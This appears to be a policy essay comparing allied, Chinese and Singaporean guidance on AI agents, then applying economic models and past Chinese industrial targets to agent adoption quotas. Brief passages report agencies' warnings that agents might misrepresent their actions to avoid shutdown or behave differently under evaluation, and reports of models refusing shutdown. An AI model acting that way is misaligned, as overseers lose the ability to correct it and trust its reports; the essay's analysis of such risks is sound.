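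### Singapore and the comparison

Singapore published its framework for agents on 22 January 2026, before either of the others, and tried to serve both aims in one voluntary text. In it, Singapore asks firms to choose suitable uses and limit the agent's powers in advance, set checkpoints where a human must give approval, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train the people who use it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued version 1.5, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May. This version drew on feedback from more than 60 organisations and kept the same four parts, according to *Agentic AI*, a post on the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

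| | Allied guidance | China's agent opinions | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | Policy; regulators add the binding detail | Voluntary |
| Where to start | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Easier uses first, within 19 named scenarios | Uses the firm assesses as suitable |
| Human control | A human approves high-impact actions | The user keeps the final say | A human approves at set checkpoints |
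| Records and checks | Logs of all agent operations | Traceable behaviour in key scenarios | Baseline testing, transparency for users |
| Promotion | None; suggests simpler alternatives | Pilots, app stores, matchmaking with suppliers | Aims to leave space for innovation |
| New state powers | None | Filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors | None |

All three call for people to keep control over important decisions, and none recommends giving an agent full access on its first day. The Chinese authorities want to proceed "from the easy to the difficult and step by step", in the translation published by Sinocism.

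An easy task isn't necessarily low-risk. Deleting duplicate supplier records is easy for an agent, but a mistake could wipe out a firm's payment history. Planning a week of menus for the staff canteen may be harder, with little at stake. A programme that starts with easy tasks selects for likely success rather than for limited harm if the agent fails. Both criteria often favour the same tasks, but when they don't, a ministry in a hurry has a reason to prefer the easy ones.

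The texts also differ on who chooses the tasks for agents. *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), a University of Hong Kong page, calls China's list of scenarios a "typical top-down approach" and contrasts it with Singapore's bottom-up one. Like Singapore, the allied agencies leave the choice of task to the organisation, but they urge caution much more strongly.

For sensitive work, China's approach may become legally stricter than the allied one, even as its government pushes harder for adoption. If Chinese regulators use the powers the opinions describe, a hospital supplier in Chengdu could have to file its agent, pass a test and accept a recall. Under the allied guidance alone, a supplier in Manchester could ignore every recommendation without breaking a rule, although health and data protection law would still apply.

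Chinese and allied assumptions about loss of control also differ. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that computing quotas, spending ceilings, access permissions and shutdown are enough to contain an agent, and that catastrophic scenarios are overstated. The allied agencies recommend most of the same controls but also warn that an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. This gap may be narrowing, since China's safety framework now cites reports of models that refused to shut down.

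### How voluntary advice becomes binding

Even without penalties of its own, the allied guidance can acquire force through courts, regulators, customers and insurers.

#### Negligence

In a negligence case, the injured party usually has to show that a firm failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Official guidance can help a court decide what was reasonable. Suppose an attacker takes over a company's AI purchasing agent and changes a contract, and a supplier loses money. The supplier's lawyer could point out that six security agencies had described nearly the same attack in May 2026 and listed ways to prevent it. The company would then struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

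A firm sued after departing from the guidance might still win, because the agencies state that their material is general and isn't legal advice, and a court could accept that the firm's other precautions were good enough. Following the guidance can also protect a firm, since classifying its agent's actions, limiting access and keeping logs gives it evidence of care. Even a sceptical manager therefore has a reason to follow the guidance, or at least to keep the records.

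Chinese courts have begun to set out when an AI provider is at fault. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about a university and got a wrong campus address. The chatbot insisted it was right, promised 100,000 yuan if it proved wrong, and invited the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026, according to Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG. The court found that the provider had done enough on the points it examined, which Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) lists as strictly reviewing illegal content, clearly disclosing the tool's limits and taking practical steps to improve accuracy.

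China has no dedicated AI law, as the Supreme People's Court noted when it issued 24 articles on AI disputes in September 2026 (*最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Under these articles, courts should decide liability by fault unless a law sets a stricter rule, and should be careful about holding providers of generative AI liable. Members of the court's judicial committee nonetheless insisted that companies can't take the profit without the responsibility, the court's newspaper reported in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). A provider that overlooks an obvious infringement may still be liable.

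The Hangzhou test would probably be harder for a defendant to pass with an agent than with a chatbot. The chatbot's provider had given a warning and its user could have checked the address, whereas a supplier who loses money to somebody else's purchasing agent has seen no warning and had no chance to check anything. But accountability risk helps the defendant, because the supplier may struggle to prove fault if nobody can establish which agent, tool or employee caused a payment to go wrong. Courts could counter this by treating missing logs as a failure of care in itself, but it is too early to know whether they will.

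#### Regulators and contracts

Sector regulators can act without waiting for a lawsuit. The French data protection authority has published a note on agents, and Inside Global Tech lists commentary by its British and Spanish counterparts. These notes create no new law, but firms can use them to judge how authorities that can already impose fines are likely to apply existing rules to an agent that reads customer files. Singapore's framework is likewise voluntary, but organisations stay legally accountable for what their agents do, as Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains.

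Procurement can bind firms more directly. If a health service put the allied guidance into its contracts, a supplier that gave its agent unrestricted access would be in breach, even though the guidance is voluntary. Smaller firms further down the supply chain would then face the same terms.

Governments can also use procurement to promote agents. A Shanghai tender on 上海政府采购网, the city's procurement site, offers up to 65.98 million yuan for a set of shared agents and knowledge bases for government work, under a contract that runs to the end of 2027. It also makes payment conditional on compliance with "XC", the usual shorthand for China's programme to replace foreign technology with domestic products. A buyer could write other policy preferences into a contract in the same way, such as least privilege or the number of departments that must have an agent.

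Insurance could also push firms to follow the guidance, though this is more speculative. Cyber insurers commonly ask applicants about basic security measures such as multi-factor authentication, and they could add questions about agents' permissions and human approval. A firm whose answers showed weak controls might pay more or lose cover for agent errors, and one that answered falsely might have its claim rejected. But insurers need data on losses to price a risk well, and they have few years of data on agents.

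These pressures mostly come late. A subsidy or a good performance review can come within months of installing an agent, while a lawsuit comes years later, if at all, and only after somebody has suffered a loss and traced its cause. Contract terms are the main exception, because the buyer can check them before paying. A government that wants both fast adoption and caution would therefore probably get more from its own purchasing rules than from further advice.

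### The cost of staying with low-risk tasks

One objection to limiting agents to low-risk tasks is that much of their value comes from riskier ones. A ZTE vice president told Xinhua that the company's Nanjing factory, where agents decide which materials go where, had cut the distance travelled to collect materials by 60%, from more than 400,000 metres a month to about 160,000. The figure comes from the company and measures distance rather than profit, but a factory that used agents only to draft emails would be unlikely to achieve a similar reduction.

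Whether the guidance would have prevented this depends on what counts as low-risk. A box sent to the wrong place can stop a production line for an hour, but the mistake is visible and reversible, so a firm could reasonably reach this kind of deployment after a few stages. Medical diagnosis, large payments and control of a power grid are not low-risk, and for those the limit does mean forgoing benefits for now.

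Cyber defence is the most awkward case for the agencies. The Australian Signals Directorate thinks agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. But an agent that hunts for intruders needs to see sensitive systems, and one that blocks intruders must be able to interrupt important services. Attackers can use agents without restriction, while defenders who use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks give up much of that help.

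The agencies reply that caution should have priority "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". Waiting has some value if the firm learns something in the meantime, and a mistake with a power grid may be impossible to undo, so this is a good answer for the next year or two. It gets weaker with time because the agencies name no test for maturity and nobody is responsible for announcing it. A firm could wait for a standard that never comes, or decide on its own, under deadline pressure, that the methods are mature enough. The agencies could help by publishing example thresholds for a few common jobs, such as approving invoices or resetting passwords, and revising them as evidence comes in.

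## What economic theory predicts when a firm faces both

Suppose a company has ten workflows that agents could take over. Seven are low-risk and profitable, such as drafting orders for a manager to sign. The other three involve moving money. Each of those would earn the company $50,000 a year, but would also carry a 2% chance each year of an irreversible $5 million loss, for example because an attacker takes over the agent and empties an account. That risk costs $100,000 a year on average, so each of the three workflows would lose the company an average of $50,000 a year. These figures are hypothetical, and few real companies know their risks this precisely.

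Without any target, the company automates the seven safe workflows and leaves the other three to people. This already meets a 70% target and follows the allied guidance. A 90% target requires automating two of the risky workflows as well, which would lose the company $100,000 a year in total. The company will comply only if the reward for meeting the target, or the penalty for missing it, exceeds that loss.

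The firm may have a cheaper way to comply. If it can relabel an old script as an agent for $5,000, relabelling two would bring its reported adoption rate to 90% for $10,000. A $15,000 reward would then be enough to induce the firm to do this. Relabelling is safer than real compliance when the old scripts can't make payments, because there is no risk of them making fraudulent ones. But the government pays for adoption that didn't happen, and may later cite the reported rate as evidence that agents are safe at scale.

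### Rewarding what can be counted

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them well. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus based on measured results, and decides how to divide attention between tasks. In the version relevant here, the burden of the work depends only on the total attention the worker gives to all tasks, so a higher bonus for one task draws attention away from the others.

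For example, a manager might spend 25 hours a week installing agents and 15 checking their permissions. The company then offers $1,000 for every agent installed but nothing for good permissions, because they are hard to measure. An hour of checking is as tiring as an hour of installing but now earns less, so a manager who cares only about pay and effort moves all 15 hours to installing, while a conscientious manager moves fewer. Either way, the company gets more agents and less careful access controls.

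Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the best bonus for a task can be zero, even when the employer can measure that task well. The harder the competing tasks are to measure, the weaker the bonus should be. Their main example was a dispute over paying teachers by pupils' test scores, which critics thought would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and writing. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test, much as a firm might relabel a script as an agent to meet a quota.

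The result depends on the two tasks competing for time. If the company's software refuses to launch an agent until someone has reviewed its permissions, the manager can't earn the bonus without that review. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar point, that an employer who can't reward a task can restrict the activities that compete with it. Least privilege works much better as such a restriction when software enforces it than when busy managers are asked to follow it.

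They also suggest dividing jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. A company could pay its deployment team a bonus and its security team a fixed salary, and let only the security team grant access. The UAE's programme partly departs from this approach because it assesses the same ministers on both how well and how quickly they adopt agents. Speed is much easier to measure than quality, so the theory predicts that ministers will focus more on speed.

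### What a trial is worth

In the example, the company treats the 2% risk as fixed, but in practice it could learn more about the risk before deciding. Economists first studied the value of waiting to learn in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development. A developer who leaves a valley wild this year can still build there next year, but can't restore it after building if it turns out to have been worth more untouched. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book, *Investment Under Uncertainty*, developed the same idea for companies deciding when to spend money they can't recover on a factory.

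Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set the two models side by side and showed that the extra value of waiting has the same form in both:

option value = E[max(deploy, don't deploy)] − max(E[deploy], E[don't deploy])

Here E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the facts before choosing, and the second is the result for someone who has to choose first. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, later distinguished the environmental version of option value, which measures the value of learning once you have held back, from the investment version, which measures the net value of holding back.

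Suppose the company can run a $10,000 trial on a risky workflow. The trial shows whether the yearly risk of the $5 million loss is 0.2% or 3.8%. Before the trial, the two are equally likely, so the average risk is 2%.

| Choice | If the risk is 0.2% | If the risk is 3.8% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | +$40,000 | −$140,000 | −$50,000 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial first, deploy only if the risk is low | +$30,000 | −$10,000 | +$10,000 |

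The option value is $20,000, half of $40,000. Subtracting the trial's $10,000 cost leaves $10,000, so a workflow that the company should previously have left alone is now worth trying.

A deadline that falls before the trial ends eliminates this gain, because the company has to deploy without a trial or miss the target. Deploying without a trial is $60,000 worse per workflow than trying first, so the reward needed to get the company to 90% rises from $100,000 to $120,000. With a later deadline, the company would try all three workflows. If their risks are independent, there is an even chance that at least two turn out to be safe, in which case the government would get its 90% without paying anything.

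Waiting has value here only because the company learns. Fisher states that nobody gains by postponing if no information arrives in the meantime. A company that waits a year for standards to mature and tests nothing still faces the same 2% and still gets zero. It benefits from waiting only if someone else tests and publishes the results.

The trial must also give the right answer at least about 89% of the time to be worth its cost. Otherwise, the company should go back to leaving the workflow alone. That is a demanding standard, given the six agencies' warning that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

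#### When the technology keeps improving

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) adds rapid technical progress to this kind of choice. In the model, a company can deploy now, run a pilot, or wait a period and see how good AI has become. If it deploys now, it earns money at once but gets only a share of later improvements, because upgrading means reworking software and procedures. A pilot earns nothing directly, but it builds skills that the company will use if it deploys later. It is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of those skills exceeds the pilot's cost.

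Faster expected progress can therefore be a reason to commit later. Leaving aside what a company learns from running a full system, faster expected progress favours waiting if the chance that the company will want to deploy next period exceeds the share of improvements that a system deployed now would capture. If the chance is 70% and the share is 30%, good news about next year's models makes full deployment this year relatively less attractive. If the company can swap models cheaply, the share might be 90%, and the same news would favour deploying now.

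This supports the agencies' emphasis on reversibility, for reasons unrelated to security. It also suggests that a target with a near deadline will leave some companies with agents they soon want to replace. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, leaves competition out of the model, which probably makes waiting look better than it is for a company with aggressive rivals.

### A fixed number or a price

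A government that wants more adoption can fix a number, such as 70%, or change the price, for example with a subsidy for each workflow. If it knew every company's costs, either method could produce the same result. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked which works better when the government is unsure of those costs, and derived this approximation:

advantage of a price = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

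The term σ² measures the government's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit. C″ is how steeply that cost rises as output grows. B″ is negative, and its size shows how quickly the benefit of one more unit falls. A fixed quantity is better than a price if the benefits curve more sharply than the costs, and worse if they curve less.

Benefits curve sharply when falling slightly short is a disaster. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights, where it would be reckless to set a price and hope that enough planes turn up. A shortage of one type of ball bearing can likewise leave a whole production chain idle. Adoption of agents doesn't seem to have a similar threshold at 70%, since a country at 68% would look much like one at 72%. The most likely exception is probably agents that trade with each other, which may be of little use until enough suppliers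 and customers have them.

Weitzman also found that prices gain an advantage over quotas when there are many producers with different costs. For example, two companies might have ten workflows each, of which nine are safe to automate at the first company and five at the second. If each must automate 70%, the second has to deploy two risky workflows and loses an expected $100,000 a year. If the government instead pays each company a subsidy of $20,000 per automated workflow, the first automates nine and the second five. Adoption across the two companies is still 70%, and neither deploys a risky workflow.

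China's national rate allows this kind of averaging until local officials start applying it company by company. Its compute and model vouchers work more like a price than a quota. But a price can be wrong too. A subsidy above $50,000 per workflow would make even the risky workflows worth deploying, and a voucher that pays the same for every agent gives a company no reason to prefer safe ones.

Harm seems more likely than benefit to rise suddenly at some level of adoption. If one flaw could disable every power company that uses the same agent, the damage might jump once enough of them depend on it. Weitzman's reasoning would then favour a fixed limit on such uses and subsidies for harmless ones. Combining an adoption quota with voluntary safety advice does roughly the opposite, because it fixes the quantity where precision matters least.

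### How fast a whole economy should adopt

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly society should adopt a technology that raises growth but might do lasting harm. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new one may lead to a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. Society starts with a belief *μ* that a disaster will come. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate *λ* per year, and a sector that is using the technology at that point can't switch back with probability *η*. A planner should adopt the technology in a sector when

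this year's gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (the future value lost if the sector is stuck)

Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so more sectors pass the test, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption should optimally start slowly and accelerate once people are reasonably sure the technology is safe.

As an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it arrives, a 50% chance that a sector is stuck, and damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to about 13% after ten years without one and to about 8% after twenty. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years,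 because the technology's potential for damage grows along with its abilities.

The 40-year figure depends on a few parameters that nobody can estimate well, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge, so it is not a forecast and would be an unfair basis for criticizing China's 2030 deadline. If damage is small relative to what a sector produces, faster growth speeds up the best adoption path instead of slowing it. The damage is surely that small for many uses of agents, such as drafting emails.

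China's targets imply a steep rise to 70% adoption by 2027, followed by another 20 percentage points over the next three years, so most of the adoption would happen when people know least about the risks. That is nearly the opposite of the optimal path in the model for technologies that can do serious, lasting damage. This mismatch matters much less if the early adoption consists of phones and drafting tools.

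#### Learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, no matter how few people use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if harms show up only in real use. *Economic Policy* published the final version in 2025.

Gans's model has two periods, and wider use in the first makes it more likely that any harm comes to light. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. With a 30% chance that it is harmful, the expected result in the first period is 1 − (0.3 × 4) = −0.2, so a planner who ignored learning would reject the technology. But full use also reveals whether the technology is harmful. The planner can then switch off a harmful technology or, with 70% probability,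 keep a safe one and gain another 1 in the second period. If the planner values the second period at 90% of the first, adopting is worth −0.2 + (0.9 × 0.7 × 1) = +0.43.

If nobody can switch the technology off, there is also a 30% chance of a net loss of 3 in the second period, and full adoption is worth −0.38. The argument for speed therefore depends heavily on whether adoption can be reversed. Gans compares each case with one in which the planner can't learn at all. An "optimist" is a planner who would adopt even without learning more.

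| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

Some harms seem to appear only in use. Gans points to education, where a laboratory test could show that AI makes assessment harder but would miss how pupils and schools adapt over several years. A test would probably also miss how managers behave when they approve an agent's hundredth draft.

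Rare, severe losses are harder to learn about through deployment. If the company in the example deploys one risky workflow and has a year without a loss, the probability that the risk is 3.8% falls only from 50% to 49%. If 100 companies share the same unknown risk, report honestly and all have a loss-free year, the probability falls to about 2.5%. But if the risk is 3.8%, those companies should expect about four losses, or $19 million, and a good $10,000 trial would have given them the same information.

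Learning by using also requires someone to report the harm. A manager whose bonus depends on adoption has a reason to describe a failed deployment as a minor early problem, and then the government pays for the experiment without learning that it failed. Companies learn mainly about the uses they try, so a million agents that draft invoices reveal little about what happens when agents can pay invoices.

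Gans's policy advice is more cautious than "adopt faster." In the 2024 opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, an approach close to staged deployment. Gans and the six agencies would probably disagree more about how many companies should start now than about how each should start.

### When someone else bears the loss

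So far the company has paid for all of its own mistakes. Suppose it bears only 20% of the $5 million, and customers and suppliers bear the rest. This could happen because the victims can't prove who was at fault, or because the company has only $1 million in assets and would go bankrupt before paying more.

| Choice for one risky workflow | Company bears the whole loss | Company bears 20% |
|---|---|---|
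| Deploy now | −$50,000 | +$30,000 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |
| Trial first | +$10,000 | +$20,000 |

Deploying at once is now the most profitable choice. The $10,000 trial is a waste because the company would deploy even at a risk of 3.8%, where it still expects to earn $12,000 a year. It therefore deploys all three risky workflows and gains $90,000 a year, while other people lose an expected $240,000. The company reaches 100% adoption without a target, so a 90% target changes nothing. Advice to run trials first also has no effect, unless the company cares about its reputation or the people it might harm.

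The trial becomes the company's best choice once the company bears more than about 37% of the loss. Courts, regulators and contracts could each raise its share, as described in the discussion of the guidance's legal force. In a separate paper, Gans found that liability after the fact outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. That finding is less convincing for a small company with access to other people's money, because the company can't pay damages that exceed its own assets.

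Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that, across the whole economy, companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too early and may start with the wrong uses. Social media platforms, for instance, could profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to everyone else. A penetration target doesn't correct the order of adoption, because companies can still start with whatever is cheapest for them.

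Acemoglu and Lensman's preferred remedy is a tax on each use equal to the expected damage that the user doesn't bear. For a risky workflow in the example, that is $80,000 a year. The tax would have to change with the evidence. If a trial shows that the risk is 0.2%, the right tax is only $8,000, and a government that kept charging $80,000 would block a workflow worth having. If regulators can't set taxes by sector, they can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until they know more. This resembles the agencies' advice to start with low-risk tasks, but it would be mandatory for companies.

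In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by using and learning by waiting in one model. The company in their model may ignore some of the harm it causes or receive an outsized share of the gains, and the regulator doesn't know what the company knows. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adjustable speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period and changes as new information arrives. The company can always scale up more slowly than the cap allows.

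Leaving the company free to go slowly makes sense because a company in this model is always at least as keen to expand as society should be. If it still holds back, it has probably seen something worrying or sees value in waiting for more information, and society benefits from its restraint. A minimum adoption target overrides this restraint. In the ten-workflow example, a ministry that pushes the company from 70% to 90% makes it expand beyond the point where it would have stopped, given what it knows.

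This model leaves out a reasonable case for targets. A company may adopt slowly because the benefits go to others, for example when competitors copy what it has learned or hire the staff it has trained. Its reluctance would then not be evidence of danger, and a subsidy could make everyone better off. A government could check which explanation fits by asking companies why they have left a workflow to people. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the cap should be and how to enforce it, which would be difficult for software that companies can copy in minutes.

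### Rivals and prestige

Most of these models leave out competition. If the company in the example would lose $70,000 a year in business to a rival by leaving a risky workflow to people, deploying an untested agent, at minus $50,000, becomes better than staying out, even without a government reward. A trial fast enough to lose no customers would still be the best choice, at minus $25,000, so competition strengthens the case for fast trials as well as fast deployment.

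Prestige has a similar effect. A chief executive who thinks a reputation for leading in AI is worth more than $50,000 per workflow will deploy the risky workflows, even if the company bears the whole loss. Officials who compete for promotion, and states that compete with each other, may value a high adoption figure even more. None of the four theories measures the size of these motives, which could easily outweigh a subsidy or a security notice. The example's thresholds are therefore more reliable for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

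### Which targets fit the guidance

The company could also reach 90% by letting agents prepare payments in the risky workflows while a person checks and sends each one. Suppose this earns only $10,000 a year per workflow but carries almost no risk. If the target counts such uses, the company meets it and gains $20,000 a year from the two extra workflows. It needs no reward to do this, and it collects the records it would need before giving the agents more authority.

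If the target counts only agents that act on their own, drafting doesn't count towards it, and the company must again choose between an expected loss and a missed target. Under other counting rules, other responses are cheapest.

| What officials count or reward | The company's cheapest response | Fit with cautious guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Departments with any agent | Draft-only agents, or relabelled scripts | Good, though it may achieve little |
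| Share of workflows, with drafts included | Draft-only agents in the risky workflows | Good |
| Share of tasks done without a human | Agents with authority to pay | Poor |
| Early completion | Skip the trial | Poor |
| Workflows that have passed a trial | Run trials, or make them easy to pass | Good if the trials are honest |

The UAE's emphasis on autonomy points towards the third row, and its emphasis on speed towards the fourth. China's undefined 70% target could fall into either of the first two rows.

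Counting completed trials is the most promising of these for a government that wants both speed and caution, because it rewards companies for learning. Even the company that bears only 20% of its losses would run a trial for any reward above $10,000. But that company would still deploy after a bad result, so the government would have to make the result binding. It would also need independent examiners to stop managers from making the trials easier.

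## Studies of past state targets: did they spread useful technology?

A target can succeed on quantity and still fail on quality or cost, so economists who study past targets try to measure all three. They also have to estimate what would have happened without the policy. One method, called *difference-in-differences*, compares changes at firms that the policy favoured with changes at similar firms that it didn't. If research spending rises from 4% to 6% of sales at the favoured firms and from 3% to 4% at the others, the policy's estimated effect is one percentage point rather than two. Another method is to model a whole industry using company data, then simulate it without the subsidies.

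Both methods mostly measure the effect of the money that came with a target, rather than the effect of the target itself. They also leave out injuries and breakdowns in rushed programmes. Research on China is thin as well. *Industrial policy and technology linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) agrees with an earlier survey that described this research as "scant relative to its scale and notoriety".

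Ships and cars are imperfect comparisons for agents. An inspector can count ships at a dock, but agents are harder to count because a firm can create one in an afternoon or relabel an old script as one. Patents are a closer comparison because a firm can file many weak ones cheaply, so they are probably the best guide to how firms would game an agent target. Electric cars are more useful for judging whether wide use makes a technology better and cheaper. No earlier case carries a similar security risk. An idle shipyard wastes money, but a forgotten agent with access to a payment system also gives attackers a way in.

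### Ships: the target met, the money mostly lost

In 2006 China's government set a goal of building 15 million deadweight tons of ships a year by 2010 and 22 million by 2015 (deadweight is the load a ship can carry). Shipyards reached both goals several years early. In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) studied what the policy cost, using data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014. China didn't publish its subsidies, so they inferred them from how shipyards' costs changed once the policy began, comparing them with Japanese and South Korean yards where possible.

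China's shipbuilding subsidies came to an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) between 2006 and 2013, nearly half the industry's revenue. The money raised China's share of the world market by 42%, and 143 firms entered the industry instead of an estimated 64. But only 30% of China's extra production added to world output, while the other 70% replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built.

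In the long run, each 100 yuan of subsidy raised Chinese shipyards' profits by only 18 yuan. The total gain was 24 yuan including the benefit to Chinese shipowners, who paid less for ships.

Returns depended heavily on the form of the subsidy. Used alone, investment subsidies returned 74 yuan for every 100 spent, production subsidies returned 50, and entry subsidies, such as cheap land for new firms, returned 32. Yet entry subsidies took more than two-thirds of the money. They attracted small, high-cost yards that were more likely than older ones to sit idle. A voucher for a company's first agent has a similar weakness, because it pays for starting a project whether or not anyone uses the result.

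Returns also depended on when the government gave subsidies and which yards received them. Subsidies during the boom of 2006 to 2008 returned 38 yuan per 100, against 70 for the same spending in the slump that followed, but the government spent 90% of the money in the boom. From 2013 it published a "White List" of favoured yards. Subsidising the most profitable yards would have returned 71 yuan per 100, compared with 37 for subsidising every yard. However, only 31 of the 56 yards on the official list were among the best 56 in the model.

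China may have wanted more than profitable shipyards. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the extra ships cut freight rates by 6% and raised China's trade by $144 billion a year, while subsidies averaged $11.3 billion. The calculation is rough, and a dollar of trade is worth much less to a country than a dollar of profit, but the extra trade could make the programme look considerably better.

### "Made in China 2025": more research, no visible productivity gain

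In 2015 China launched "Made in China 2025", a plan to upgrade ten industries, including robotics, aircraft and electric cars. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, compared 718 listed manufacturers that the policy seemed to favour with 939 others between 2011 and 2018. The government never published a list of beneficiaries, so Branstetter and Li searched annual reports for the policy's name and counted a company as favoured from the first year its report mentioned it.

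After that year, favoured companies received about 20% more in innovation subsidies than expected based on the comparison group. Their research spending rose by about 0.45 percentage points of sales, from a sample average near 4%. Their total subsidies, profit margins and productivity didn't clearly rise. The best estimate is that productivity, measured as output from a given set of inputs, rose by 1%, with a plausible range from −2% to +5%. A modest benefit is therefore possible, and more could have appeared after 2018.

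The comparison has weaknesses. Companies with more patents were more likely to join the programme, and the favoured firms were already ahead on several measures before 2015, according to *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. When Branstetter and Li instead counted every firm in a targeted industry as favoured, the rise in innovation subsidies was no longer statistically significant.

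Averages can also hide successes in particular industries. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* found the largest gains where an industry needed a lot of capital, had a large and often state-supported market, or was too new to have an established global leader. AI agents arguably meet the last two conditions. But these gains went to companies producing a technology, while China's 70% target concerns the people and organizations using it.

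### Patents: officials who could count but not judge

China's five-year plans set targets of 3.3 invention patents per 10,000 people for 2015 and 12 for 2020, according to Landslide (2022), a magazine of the American Bar Association. Local governments and industrial parks offered money for filing patent applications. By 2020 China accounted for 46% of the world's patent applications.

Patent quality fell as the number of patents rose. In *China's Low-Productivity Innovation Drive*, Ang, Jia and colleagues (2023) scored the novelty of 4.6 million patents filed between 1990 and 2014 and found that targets, combined with political competition, led local governments to put relatively more effort into patents with little new in them.

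In *Haste makes waste?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how much of the decline the subsidies caused. They called a patent "radical" if a US patent cited it within five years. Compared with the trend before 2008, Chinese firms produced about 35% more patents afterwards, but the radical share fell by 41%. Using a model of firms choosing between radical and minor inventions, they attribute 29% of the extra patents and 56% of the fall in the radical share to subsidies that rewarded the number of patents. They estimate that, on balance, these subsidies cut productivity growth by 0.19 percentage points a year.

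*Bureaucratic Bean Counting and Patent Subsidies* explains that InnoCom, a large subsidy programme, gave firms an "A" on its patent criterion if they had at least six patents or similar rights, however weak. A firm with five good patents therefore had a strong reason to file a worthless sixth. In *Mild Government Failure*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2023) estimated that China's largest innovation subsidy programme had a return of −19.7%, but that the return would have been +7.8% if officials could have told good patents from bad. Officials who count AI agents would have the same difficulty telling good ones from bad.

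Not every study found a fall in quality. *Could government lead the way?* found that patent subsidies raised both the number and the quality of patents in Chinese provinces from 1995 to 2010. Most of that period came before the national campaign of 2006 and its targets, and the subsidies focused on inventors' expenses. Helping inventors pay for a patent may do less harm than telling an official how many patents to deliver, but this explanation is uncertain because the two studies measure quality differently.

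The government changed the measure after about fifteen years. The plan for 2021 to 2025 counts "high-value" patents, such as those in strategic industries or with protection abroad, according to Mathys & Squire's *China sets new targets for high-value patents in ambitious five-year plan* (2022).

### How a target grows on its way down

China's economic growth targets show how local officials respond to a target from Beijing. For *Target Setting in Tournaments* (2017, published in *The Economic Journal* in 2019), Li, Liu and colleagues collected the growth targets set by each level of government. Although these targets have been guidelines rather than orders since China's market reforms, local leaders usually set higher ones than their superiors did.

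| Year | Central target | Average provincial target | Average city target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 8.0% | 10.3% | 13.0% |
| 2011 | 8.0% | 11.0% | 13.7% |
| 2015 | 7.0% | 8.3% | 8.7% |

In 2006, the average city was aiming for growth 63% higher than the central government's target. Li and colleagues attribute this to competition for promotion. A superior sets a high target to signal that growth will count heavily in promotions, and subordinates respond by working harder. If the target is too high, some of them give up. Officials with fewer rivals have better odds of promotion, so they will tolerate a higher target before giving up. About 31 provincial leaders compete nationally, but a typical province has only 10 or 11 cities, so targets are higher at the city level.

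The data fit this explanation, but it is probably incomplete. Doubling the number of economically important cities in a province from six to twelve would lower its average target from 9.24% to 8.48%. That drop of 0.76 percentage points is small compared with the gap of nearly three points between provinces and cities in 2006.

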